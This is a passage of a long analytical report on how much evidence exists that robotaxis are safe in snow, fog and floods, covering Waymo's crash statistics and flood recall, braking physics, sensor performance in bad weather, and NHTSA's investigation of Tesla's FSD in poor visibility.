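Waymo argues that at its scale, challenging situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car happen regularly, and that its crash rates wouldn't be so much lower than those of human drivers if its cars couldn't handle many of them. That is a good argument about pedestrians and red-light runners, because handling them badly would soon raise the crash rate. It doesn't work for snow, which the cars have hardly encountered, and it is weak for any emergency so rare that failing every time would barely change the crash rate.

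### How many miles in snow would be enough?

The rule of three gives the minimum distance needed to support each claim about snow, assuming no crashes of the relevant kind. The table also shows how long a fleet would take to cover that distance if it drove 30,000 miles each snowy day, for example with 200 cars driving 150 miles each.

| Outcome to rule out | Human benchmark, per million miles | Snow miles needed with none | Snowy days needed |
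|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about 27 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | about 470 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | about 9,200 |

With 30 snowy days a year, the fleet could have enough evidence on injuries after one winter, but it would need about 16 winters for serious injuries and about three centuries for deaths. A company could shorten this by running many more cars in several snowy cities at once.

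These benchmarks come from all-weather driving in places with little snow (the death rate is national), because comparable figures for people driving in snow aren't available for Waymo's cities. If human drivers have twice as many injury crashes per mile in snow, 0.4 million miles in snow without an injury crash would be enough to show that the cars do better than people in those conditions.

The zero-crash test is also rather strict. A car whose injury rate in snow was as low as Waymo's ordinary 0.67 would have about a 41% chance of failing by having at least one injury crash in 0.8 million miles. A better plan would be to drive about 1.7 million miles and allow up to two injury crashes. A car at the human benchmark would pass that test only 5% of the time, while a car at 0.67 would pass about 90% of the time. The company would have to fix the distance and the number of allowed crashes beforehand,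 because extending the test after each disappointing result would give a bad car more chances to pass.

In October 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* reported "tens of thousands of miles in diverse, snowy conditions", driven in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The total is presumably higher now, since Waymo began driving in Minneapolis that November and its test cars have been through another winter, though an unusually dry one in Denver.

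If the October figure meant 50,000 miles, that would be about a sixteenth of the distance needed for the injury claim. A car at the human benchmark would drive that far without an injury crash about 83% of the time, and a car with ten times the injury-crash rate would do so about 15% of the time. Having no injury crashes over that distance would therefore be some evidence that the car isn't terrible in snow, but very little evidence that it's better than a human driver.

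Even this may be too generous, because Waymo didn't say how many crashes happened in those miles, or how many of the miles the cars drove without a test driver ready to brake. Separate evidence for packed snow, slush and ice would require 0.8 million miles on each.

Tens of thousands of test miles in snow may be plenty for finding and correcting faults, because engineers can learn a great deal from a single skid if they record the speed, the braking and the grip of the road. But that is far too few miles to establish a crash rate.

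### Head-on crashes

Rare types of crash pose the same problem as rare weather. Waymo breaks down by type the crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and the reductions for some types are very large.

| Type of crash, airbag deployed in any vehicle | Expected from human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 |
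| Head-on | 13 | 9 |

Waymo doesn't mark the head-on difference as statistically significant. Nine crashes instead of 13 would be a 31% reduction, but a fleet exactly as risky as the benchmark would have nine or fewer about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% fewer head-on crashes than human drivers to 31% more. In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues found three head-on crashes in 50 million driverless miles, less than half the human rate, but their confidence interval also includes no difference from human drivers.

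If Waymo's true reduction is 31%, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that the company would need about 940 million miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, more than three times its total to June 2026.

The result may be weaker partly because the other driver causes most of these crashes. A car can avoid many intersection crashes by stopping at red lights and watching for people who don't, but it has fewer options when somebody crosses the centre line. Teoh and colleagues looked at five possibly reportable head-on crashes involving automated vehicles from any company, some with a supervisor aboard, and did not judge the automated vehicle to be the main contributor in any of them.

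We also don't know how many head-on crashes the cars avoided. Waymo's cars could have had their nine crashes in ten encounters with oncoming vehicles or in a thousand. The benchmark doesn't help much, because it is a rate per mile, not per encounter.

### Can a crash rate move to a colder city?

Insurers have to set a price for robotaxis in a new city before the cars have any record there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposed a way to do it and tried it on Waymo's data. The approach starts from an old actuarial formula:

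estimate = *Z* × the city's own crash rate + (1 − *Z*) × the average rate across cities

*Z* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the city's record becomes more informative. Using 648 crashes reported between June 2025 and April 2026, Jang calculated a *Z* of 0.46 for Phoenix and 0.12 for Austin. Austin's own rate, including minor crashes, was 10.15 crashes per million miles, and the average was 5.59. Because Austin had relatively few miles, the formula puts its estimate at 6.12, much closer to the average than to its own rate.

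For a city where the cars have never driven, Jang's model estimates the crash rate entirely from other cities. It borrows most from those with similar road layout, population, land use and fatal crashes among human drivers. The best matches for Denver are Austin and Phoenix, with similarity scores of 0.76 and 0.74 out of 1. That may be sensible for predicting crashes on dry Denver streets, but for snowy ones it means borrowing from two cities where the cars have had almost no snow to drive in.

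Jang's model includes terms for rain and fog but not for snow, and adding one wouldn't help. The term would multiply an unknown effect by the share of driving done in snow. If that share is zero in every city in the data, the term is zero whatever the effect is, so the data can't be used to estimate the effect. The model's estimate would just reflect what its designer had assumed about snow.

Even the effect of rain is very uncertain. Jang estimates that more rain goes with more crashes, but the uncertainty is twice as large as the estimate, so more rain could easily go with fewer crashes. The data cover only four cities, which differ in many ways besides rainfall.

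Jang also tested the method by hiding each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Predictions were very poor when all cities were assumed to have the same crash rate and much better when the rates could differ. Drawing more on data from similar cities brought no clear further gain, and simulations suggested that detecting one would take about twelve cities. This is a single-author preprint, and other methods may do better, but no method can estimate the effect of snow from crash data that contain no snow, even with eight more cities like Tampa.

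There is still a reasonable case that Waymo's safety record will carry over to winter. Its injury rate varies little by location, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across all five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The safety advantage evidently holds in both desert suburbs and the crowded streets of San Francisco. Much of it probably comes from eliminating drunk, tired and distracted driving, which would still help in snow.

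The cars may also adapt better than many people. According to Waymo, its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. The company told Denver7 that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, so a car in Denver can use lessons from snowstorms in Minneapolis. A human driver who moves from Phoenix to Denver has no such help. Waymo also doesn't have to drive in the worst weather. TNW reports that its vehicles are designed to stop safely when conditions deteriorate, which the company has compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass.

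Sharing lessons across a fleet is an advantage, but some cars must drive in snow to collect lessons about it. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with the 72 expected from the benchmark, but its cars were driving on roads with good grip. That record doesn't rule out its cars running off icy bends. Front-to-rear crashes made up 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead and that most of their front-to-rear crashes involved another vehicle hitting them from behind. A robotaxi that brakes gently and early on ice can still be hit by a driver behind who can't stop.

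The strongest point in Waymo's favour is the size of its lead. The human benchmark for injury crashes is about 5.6 times Waymo's rate. If snow multiplies the human rate by *h* and Waymo's by *c*, Waymo's rate in snow would still be lower as long as *c*/*h* is below 5.6. For example, if snow doubled the human rate, Waymo's could rise elevenfold and still be lower. Someone who knows how the cars behave on ice might reasonably bet that they will stay within that margin. The 271.3 million miles can't be used to test that bet, because they provide almost no evidence about *c*.

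## How do snow, ice and fog change the driving task?

How much snow raises a self-driving car's crash rate depends on how much it limits what the car can detect and how well the car can brake and steer. These problems often occur together. Fog mainly reduces visibility and clear ice reduces grip, but a snowstorm reduces both.

### Stopping distance

The friction coefficient, written µ, is the largest force that a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the load on it. A car of mass *m* can therefore brake with a force of at most µ*mg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². To stop from speed *v*, it has to lose all its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², over the braking distance *d*:

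µ*mgd* = ½*mv*², so *d* = *v*²/(2µ*g*)

The mass cancels out, so a loaded van needs no more road than a small car with the same grip. From 50 km/h, the formula gives these distances:

| Surface | µ | Braking distance | Speed at the point where the car on asphalt has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 12 m | 0 |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 39 m | 41 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m | 47 km/h |

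A car on ice that started braking 12 metres from an obstacle would hit it at almost its original speed. Better software could prevent that only by driving more slowly beforehand or detecting the obstacle sooner, because braking harder wouldn't help.

The values of µ in the table are typical, but real roads vary a great deal. The coefficient also depends on the tyre's type and wear. Black ice may cover only part of a road, so *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) estimates the lowest coefficient within each section of road.

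A car also travels some distance before it starts to brake. If it reacts after *t* seconds, it can stop within the distance it can see, *D*, only if

*vt* + *v*²/(2µ*g*) ≤ *D*

With a reaction time of one second, the highest speeds that satisfy this are:

| Distance the car can see | Dry asphalt | Packed snow | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 117 km/h | 71 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 50 m | 76 km/h | 48 km/h | 32 km/h |
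| 25 m | 48 km/h | 32 km/h | 22 km/h |

A car that can see 100 metres ahead on dry asphalt could stop from motorway speed within that distance. If fog cuts its view to 25 metres, or if the road is icy, it has to slow to just under 50 km/h. With both fog and ice, it has to slow to 22 km/h. These limits are for a stationary obstacle, and an oncoming car would close the distance faster.

### Braking and steering share the same grip

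A tyre that is using most of its grip to turn has little left for braking. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, wrote this as a limit on the car's total acceleration:

√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ µ*g*

Cornering acceleration is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the car's speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. At 30 km/h on a bend with a 50-metre radius, it is about 1.4 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt can provide 7.8 m/s² in total, so almost all of it remains for braking. Packed snow allows about 2.5 m/s², which leaves 2.0 for braking. Ice allows only 1.0, so the car would slide outwards even without braking. At 40 km/h, the bend alone would need slightly more grip than packed snow provides.

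The same limit applies to a car that swerves around an oncoming vehicle, because any braking leaves less grip for the swerve.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of misjudging µ by simulating a car that followed another vehicle as it braked hard to a stop. They ran each control system 18 times on snow, with µ set at 0.2. A system that always assumed dry asphalt succeeded in nine runs. It usually had enough distance to stop, but it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and left its lane. A system that used a camera to recognise the snow, then slowed down and left a longer gap, succeeded in all 18.

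The simulation made recognising snow fairly easy. The researchers laid a snow texture over the road, and the camera software only had to choose between dry, wet and snowy, each with a friction value they had matched to the simulator. The test included no ice, which the software could have mistaken for a wet road. The result is good evidence that a car should adjust its limits to the surface, but it doesn't show how reliably a car could identify a real surface.

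### How a car can tell that the road is slippery

Cars have long estimated friction from the behaviour of their own wheels. Slip is the difference between the speed of a tyre's surface and the speed of the car, as a fraction of the car's speed:

slip = (*R*ω − *v*)/*v*

Here *R* is the wheel's radius and ω is its rate of rotation. If a car is braking at 50 km/h and its tyre surfaces are moving at 45 km/h, the slip is −10%. The car can estimate the forces on its tyres from its acceleration, rate of turn and wheel torque. When a tyre is slipping so much that it can't produce any more force, dividing the force on it by the load gives µ.

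But this method reveals little about grip when a car is driving gently. Braking at 1 m/s² requires a µ of only about 0.1, so the car responds much the same way on dry asphalt, packed snow and some ice. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, explains that friction is generally observable only at the limits of grip. A cautious robotaxi will rarely reach those limits, and if it does by accident, the information may come too late to help.

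Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, trained software to detect slippery roads, using about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. The better of their two models used signals such as wheel speed and torque while the car was cruising. It recognised 92% of the slippery samples and 98% of the others.

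Those figures are probably too high. Each sample covered four seconds of driving, and a new one started every tenth of a second, so neighbouring samples shared nearly all their data. The researchers assigned samples to training and testing individually, so the test could include near copies of training samples. They acknowledge this problem and their omission of wet roads and slush.

Even if the figures are right, false alarms would be a nuisance in a city with little snow. If 1% of driving is on slippery roads, the model would correctly flag 0.92% of all samples and wrongly flag about 2%, so roughly two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Hariharan and colleagues note that current emergency-braking systems assume a dry road to avoid false positives. This prevents a lot of needless braking in summer, but it also makes them brake too late on ice.

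One program's developers estimate that it would take about three seconds to report a change of road surface. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 42 metres in that time and would already be on the ice when the program reported it.

### Judging the road ahead

Cameras can record the road surface before the car reaches it. In *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, Ojala and Seppänen (2023) trained software to estimate slipperiness from windscreen camera images, using 4,330 images from a car that also had an optical road sensor. The software analysed a patch of road about 11 metres long, starting about 5 metres ahead of the sensor on the bumper. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

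That is quite accurate for telling a snowy road from a dry one, but small errors matter much more on ice. The average error is equivalent to about 0.06 on the sensor's original scale. The sensor measures the amount of snow, ice and water on the road, and Ojala and Seppänen warn that its readings are not friction coefficients, which also depend on the tyres. If the friction coefficient were wrong by the same amount, a car that estimated µ as 0.16 on ice where it was 0.10 would calculate a stopping distance of 61 metres from 50 km/h but need 98.

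The patch is also so close that a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches its far end in little more than a second. Stopping from that speed on packed snow takes 39 metres, so a view this short would help the car prepare for a slippery surface but wouldn't let it stop before reaching one.

Roadside cameras could give earlier warning. Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024), in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, trained software to estimate friction from images taken by 58 cameras along Finnish roads, then tested it at locations outside the training data. Its average error was 0.150 on the same scale, which they call "quite notable". Some of that error may come from the data, because a few friction sensors were as much as 1.5 km from the camera.

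Thin ice is a particular problem for any camera. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) notes that it can be more dangerous than thick ice because it is harder to detect. A self-driving car should therefore treat a camera image of the road as a first guess. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) does this with racing cars, using the camera for a "statistical preview" and then correcting it based on how the car responds.

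Ojala's method could also let one car warn others about a slippery bend. It picks out the moments in a recorded drive when a tyre was slipping heavily, and estimates friction along the whole route. He has shown only in simulation that it beats the usual methods. Waymo says that each of its vehicles acts as a mobile weather station and shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city. Such warnings can quickly become outdated, because a road can freeze within an hour or lose its ice when a salt truck passes.

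### What bad weather does to cameras, lidar and radar

Snow, ice and fog impair cameras more than other sensors. Fog scatters light and washes out contrast, falling snow hides distant objects, and a low sun can overwhelm part of the image, especially when it reflects off snow or a wet road. A smear of mud or patch of ice on the lens can hide a pedestrian. Cameras also need light, so a snowstorm at night is much harder for them than the same storm at noon. These limits matter especially for Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras and have crashed in low visibility.

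Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, each of which becomes a point in a three-dimensional picture. It supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it, and glare affects it little. But its pulses bounce off snowflakes, fog droplets and the spray behind a lorry, which creates points where there is nothing solid and leaves less light to return from the objects behind.

In lidar scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, Yang and Bos (2026, *Beyond the Snowflakes*) found that falling snow accounted for between 0.7% and 28% of the points, with an average of 9%. They ran five car-detection programs on scans before and after filtering out the snow, and scored them on average precision, which rewards finding real cars and penalises false alarms. Filtering improved the score by 6.7% in the Michigan data but made almost no difference in a second dataset, from Canada.

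Surprisingly, all five programs did better in heavier snow, but this trend alone doesn't show that a blizzard helps lidar. Yang and Bos found that the cars in the heavy-snow scans had more lidar points on them, which made them easier to find. They think settled snow makes a parked or slow-moving car bulkier and covers its glossy paint with a matt surface that reflects light back to the sensor from more angles.

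As with crash rates, comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of snowfall, because the heavy-snow scans differed from the others in more than the amount of snow in the air. The improvement also applies only to cars. Yang and Bos didn't test whether pedestrians become easier to find, and a person doesn't usually collect several centimetres of snow.

Software trained in good weather can do very badly in snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested such programs on the Canadian data:

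| Object to find | Score after training in clear weather | Score after adding snow data | Score after training only on the Canadian snow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.8 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Pedestrian | 11.2 | 27.4 | 41.6 |
| Truck | 4.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 |

Snow may not explain the whole gap. The clear-weather data came from a German dataset recorded with a 64-channel lidar, while the Canadian lidar had 32 channels, so the sensor and the streets changed along with the weather. Isolating the effect of weather would require testing the same car on the same streets with and without snow. Still, the scores show that good results in clear weather are a poor guide to results in snow, and that training on snow helps a lot.

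Radar has the least trouble with fog. A typical car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which mostly pass around fog droplets that are a hundredth of a millimetre across. It can measure how fast another vehicle is approaching, even when the cameras can't detect that vehicle. But radar gives a much coarser picture than lidar, so it may detect an object ahead without showing whether the object is a stalled car in the lane or a sign beside the road. Heavy rain weakens the radar signal, and a layer of wet snow or ice over the sensor can too.

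### What cleaning and combining sensors can repair

Cleaning can remove dirt and ice from the sensor itself, but it doesn't help a camera see through thick fog. Waymo says its latest system has automated cleaning with heating elements, so that its cars don't have to pull over. The company hasn't published how often the cleaning fails.

Sensor fusion, or combining data from several sensors, helps when the sensors fail in different ways. A radar may detect a car that fog hides from the camera, and a lidar may show its shape once it is closer. Fusion helps much less when heavy, wet snow coats every sensor at once, or when the sensors give conflicting readings and the software has to choose between them. Sensors also can't restore grip, so a car travelling at 50 km/h on ice will still hit a stalled lorry that it detects 60 metres away.

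Yang and colleagues complain that research on seeing through bad weather rarely affects how the car drives. Even if software recovers most of the view, the car still has to slow down for the part that remains hidden. In their simulation, the car increased its following distance as visibility fell, which requires it to estimate how poorly it can see. That is difficult because when the sensors detect nothing, the road could be empty or they could be missing something.

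### How little winter driving researchers have to learn from

The Canadian data are a standard test for driving software in snow, but they cover little driving. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) describes 75 sequences, recorded on three days around Waterloo, Ontario, that total just over 20 km. *LiSnowNet* (2022) counts 32,754 lidar scans in the dataset, but successive scans are fractions of a second apart and show much the same street. Software that does well on all of these scans could still fail in snow in another city.

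The Michigan data that Yang and Bos used contain heavier snow but only 2,050 separate scans, with 30,104 labelled cars. Yang and Bos left out other road users because the data included too few of them. The windscreen-camera study drew on 12 days of driving. Companies such as Waymo have far more data, but it is private, so outsiders can't use it to check how well a car detects its surroundings.

Some researchers generate snow on a computer, which gives them as many images as they want and the exact position of everything in them. But software trained on these images learns the programmer's idea of what snow looks like. Yang and Bos found that lidar simulations of snow mostly model the flakes in the air and ignore the snow that settles on cars, even though the settled snow mattered more in their data.

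### Covered lanes, snowbanks and other drivers

Snow also makes lanes harder to detect. For *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 images of German country roads in summer and under different amounts of snow. Two lane-detection programs trained on summer images both scored 0.92 out of 1 on summer roads, but 0.04 when snow covered the road completely. After training on snowy images, they scored about 0.75.

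This recovery is less complete than it looks, because the 0.75 measures whether the software draws the lane in the right place on a flat image. A car needs the lane's position in three dimensions to steer, and on that measure the same two programs scored under 0.3, compared with more than 0.9 in summer. Gamerdinger and colleagues got better results by detecting the reflective posts beside German country roads and calculating the lanes from them. In the deepest snow, this method scored about 0.74 in three dimensions with the best detectors. Most city streets have no such posts, though a car with a detailed map could use buildings and kerbs in a similar way if enough of them remain visible.

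Knowing where the painted lanes are may not be enough on a snowy road, because people tend to drive in the tracks left by other cars, and after a few hours of traffic two lanes may have become one. A robotaxi that kept to the buried markings could end up beside the lane everyone else is using, or partly in it. Waymo says its software also learns from what other road users are doing, as a sensible human driver would. Following the tracks can also be risky, because thick ice can contain deep ruts that make steering difficult.

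Snowploughs push snow to the side, where it narrows the road, can hide a child about to cross and gets in passengers' way. Waymo told Hunt that its cars can already identify and avoid snowbanks, but that it was still refining where they pick people up and drop them off. A passenger who arrives beside a snowbank can tap a button to make the car pull further ahead. That is practical for the passenger, but it won't help if the car has stopped in the only clear lane because it had nowhere else to stop.

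Other drivers are less predictable in snow too. Some drive very slowly while others drive as if the road were dry, and their tyres vary. Suppose a robotaxi brakes from 50 km/h with a µ of 0.25 and stops in 39 metres. If the car behind has worn tyres and gets only 0.15, it needs 66 metres, plus the distance it travels before its driver reacts. The robotaxi would have to consider the car behind when deciding how hard to brake, because stopping in the shortest possible distance could cause a rear-end crash.

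### How snow changes human crash rates

People crash more often in snow, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which crashes we count. *Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) compared snow days with dry days in the United States, using fatal crashes from 48 states between 1975 and 2000 and less serious crashes from 17 states in the 1990s. The last column below shows what the results would mean per mile if people drove 20% less on snow days, an illustrative assumption.

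| Type of crash | Number on snow days, compared with dry days | Rate per mile if people drove 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 45% more | 81% more |
| Non-fatal injury | 23% more | 54% more |
| Fatal | 7% fewer | 16% more |

Slower driving probably explains why minor crashes increased so much more than deadly ones. A car at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, so drivers who slow down may still slide into each other but are less likely to die.

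Fatal crashes may have dropped on snow days because people drove less, rather than because snow makes driving safer. If traffic fell by more than 7%, each mile driven was deadlier than on a dry day. Eisenberg and Warner also found that the first snowy day of the year was deadlier than later ones, which suggests that drivers need time to readjust to snow.

Other estimates of the overall increase are somewhat higher. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) cites research by Chang and Walker, who compared images from New York's roadside cameras with crash reports. The chance of a crash was 61% higher when their software detected snow, though it recognised only 75% of the snowy images. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that crashes and injuries can rise by 70% to 80% in rain and snow, but they don't give a source.

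### Why the human benchmark has to change with the weather

Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles comes from human drivers in cities with almost no snow. If snow raises that rate by 54%, as in the table, the benchmark for a snowy day should be about 5.8. A fleet with 5 injury crashes per million miles on snow days would look 33% worse than human drivers under the ordinary benchmark, even though it was 14% better than people driving in the same weather. The higher benchmark would also cut the 800,000 injury-free miles calculated earlier to about 520,000.

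But 5.8 may be too low for snow-covered roads, because a snow day includes the hours before the snow starts and after the ploughs have been through. If half of the miles on such days were on bare roads with the usual crash rate, people's injury crash rate on the other half would be about twice the usual rate. A robotaxi company that compared its worst hours with the human average for the whole day would therefore make its cars look worse than they are relative to human drivers.

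The comparison could also be unfair to human drivers, because ambulance crews and night-shift workers keep driving through storms when a robotaxi company suspends service. To avoid this, researchers would have to count human crashes and miles only for the hours and streets in which the robotaxis were running. They would also need a separate benchmark for each level of crash severity, because applying the 54% increase in injury crashes to deaths would overstate the human death rate and make robotaxis look safer than they are.

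Nervous drivers and those with poor tyres are more likely to stay at home in a snowstorm, so the people still driving may be better prepared than average. A robotaxi passenger in a storm might otherwise have driven herself, taken a taxi with an experienced driver, or stayed at home. The robotaxi could be safer than driving herself but more dangerous than taking the taxi or staying at home.

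## What has happened when self-driving cars met floods, fog and snow on public roads?

In October 2025, Waymo wrote that its cars successfully navigated rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and kept going at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. The car was empty and no one was hurt.

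The car's sensors detected the water, but its software responded by slowing down, which is sensible for a puddle but a very bad response to a flood.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall because, on faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, some dating back to March 2022, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

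### Why the crash rate gave no warning

Waymo's injury-crash rate has remained far below the human benchmark. A defect like this one could have stayed in the fleet for years without changing that.

A defect in how Waymo's cars handle floods could change their average injury-crash rate too little to be noticed, and so could poor driving in snow. Suppose, using invented flood figures, that the fleet meets an impassable flood on a fast road once every 20 million miles, drives in every time, and someone is hurt one time in five. That would add one injury crash per 100 million miles, raising Waymo's published rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the cars would have driven into about 14 floods and had about three injury crashes there, out of roughly 180 injury crashes of all kinds.

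The San Antonio incident would not have affected Waymo's published comparison, because nobody was injured and the published miles come from five other areas.

### What the recall changed

Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it could apply an interim remedy to every one of them on the day of the incident. In the recall report, Waymo describes using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where floods were more likely. This shrank the cars' operational design domain but did not make them better at dealing with water.

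The final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards" and refining how it operates in intense rain.

Keeping cars away from floods works only if the company can predict where it will flood. On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, heavy rain in Atlanta repeatedly trapped a Waymo carrying a newspaper reporter, and an agent twice had to reverse the car. AccuWeather also described video of a Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights.

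These cars may have been on streets the restrictions didn't cover, because the recall concerned faster roads, or the water may have risen before the weather controls took effect. Either way, the fleet still had cars that would drive into water they couldn't get through.

Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin for varying lengths of time. It had already suspended its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash-flood warning, as Small reported in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (2025).

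### Stopping in the wrong place

On November 18, 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly the average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., but the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five of its cars got stuck in flooded streets.

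A Waymo car carrying a passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, stopped in the flooded intersection of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. The company's staff spent half an hour trying to move it before they steered it remotely into the right-hand lane. Another car sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard and blocked traffic, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that a third idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside.

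The Waymo on Oak Street that Barmann described had stopped in a lane that other cars could still use, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake in San Antonio.

It is difficult to fix one of these problems without making the other worse. Let *p* be the chance that the water ahead is too deep, *D* the harm from driving into deep water, and *S* the harm from stopping for water that the car could have crossed. If the car can only stop or drive on, stopping is better when

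*pD* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* > *S*/(*S* + *D*)

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever *p*, the probability that the water is deep, is above 1%. When *p* is only slightly above 1%, about 99 of every 100 stops would be unnecessary. A car that rarely drives into floods will therefore sometimes make stops that look ridiculous, as when a Waymo in Austin would not cross a small puddle.

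*S* also depends on where the car stops. An unnecessary stop on a quiet street delays the passenger, but one in the last passable lane of a flooded road could hold up an ambulance. A better car would have more than two options. It could detect the water from further away and turn into a side street, or at least stop where others could get past. Most human drivers would try to do this, though many do drive into floods.

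Cutting the fleet and watching the forecast did not keep every Waymo car from stalling in San Francisco. The stalls don't show whether the recall worked, because the streets and the depth of the water were different from those in San Antonio, and Waymo had already reduced the number of cars exposed to the storm.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In fog, a driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is more likely to take over in time if she knows that the cameras' view is poor. Tesla therefore has software, called a degradation detection system, that is meant to recognise when the view has become too poor and warn her.

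NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, the agency found that the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

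On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* said that this step typically precedes a recall and that the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) wrote that it opened the analysis to assess whether the system can detect a degraded view and alert the driver in time to respond.

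The stopping-distance formula gives the warning time a driver needs. At 100 km/h on dry asphalt, a car needs about 49 metres to brake to a stop. A driver who takes one second to react therefore needs a warning 77 metres, or 2.8 seconds, before a stationary obstacle. A driver who takes two seconds to react needs 3.8 seconds' warning. On packed snow, even the quicker driver needs 6.7 seconds, so an alert just before impact is almost useless.

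An attentive driver can intervene without waiting for an alert, and Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. But drivers can see the fog and still assume that the car is coping with it, much as some of the people on the Swedish test track watched an obstacle approach and waited for the Volvo to brake. NHTSA made a similar point in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, which said that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for intervening.

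#### What Tesla's update might have prevented

Tesla stopped relying on radar in mid-2021 and moved to cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

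Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" was a breakthrough that eliminates the problem of glare. This might be true, because plenty of light reaches the camera in glare and the difficulty is using it. But that wouldn't mean the method also works in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light from an object before it reaches the camera.

The July letter asks for test results on photon counting and the distances at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore alarms that go off too often, but a silent yellow warning is also easier to miss.

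#### Nine crashes out of how many?

Nine crashes show that the warnings can fail, but calculating how often would require the full crash count and the exposure.

The true number of crashes is probably higher. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify crashes in which the system was on, because of limitations in its data and labelling. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. FOX 29, drawing on Reuters, reported that NHTSA was also looking at six other crashes that might be related.

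NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether a person or the software was driving. Those figures would be enough to calculate a crash rate for all weather, but a rate for fog requires the number of miles driven in fog. Nine crashes could represent a very high rate if drivers usually switch the system off when they can't see well, or a much lower one if they leave it on.

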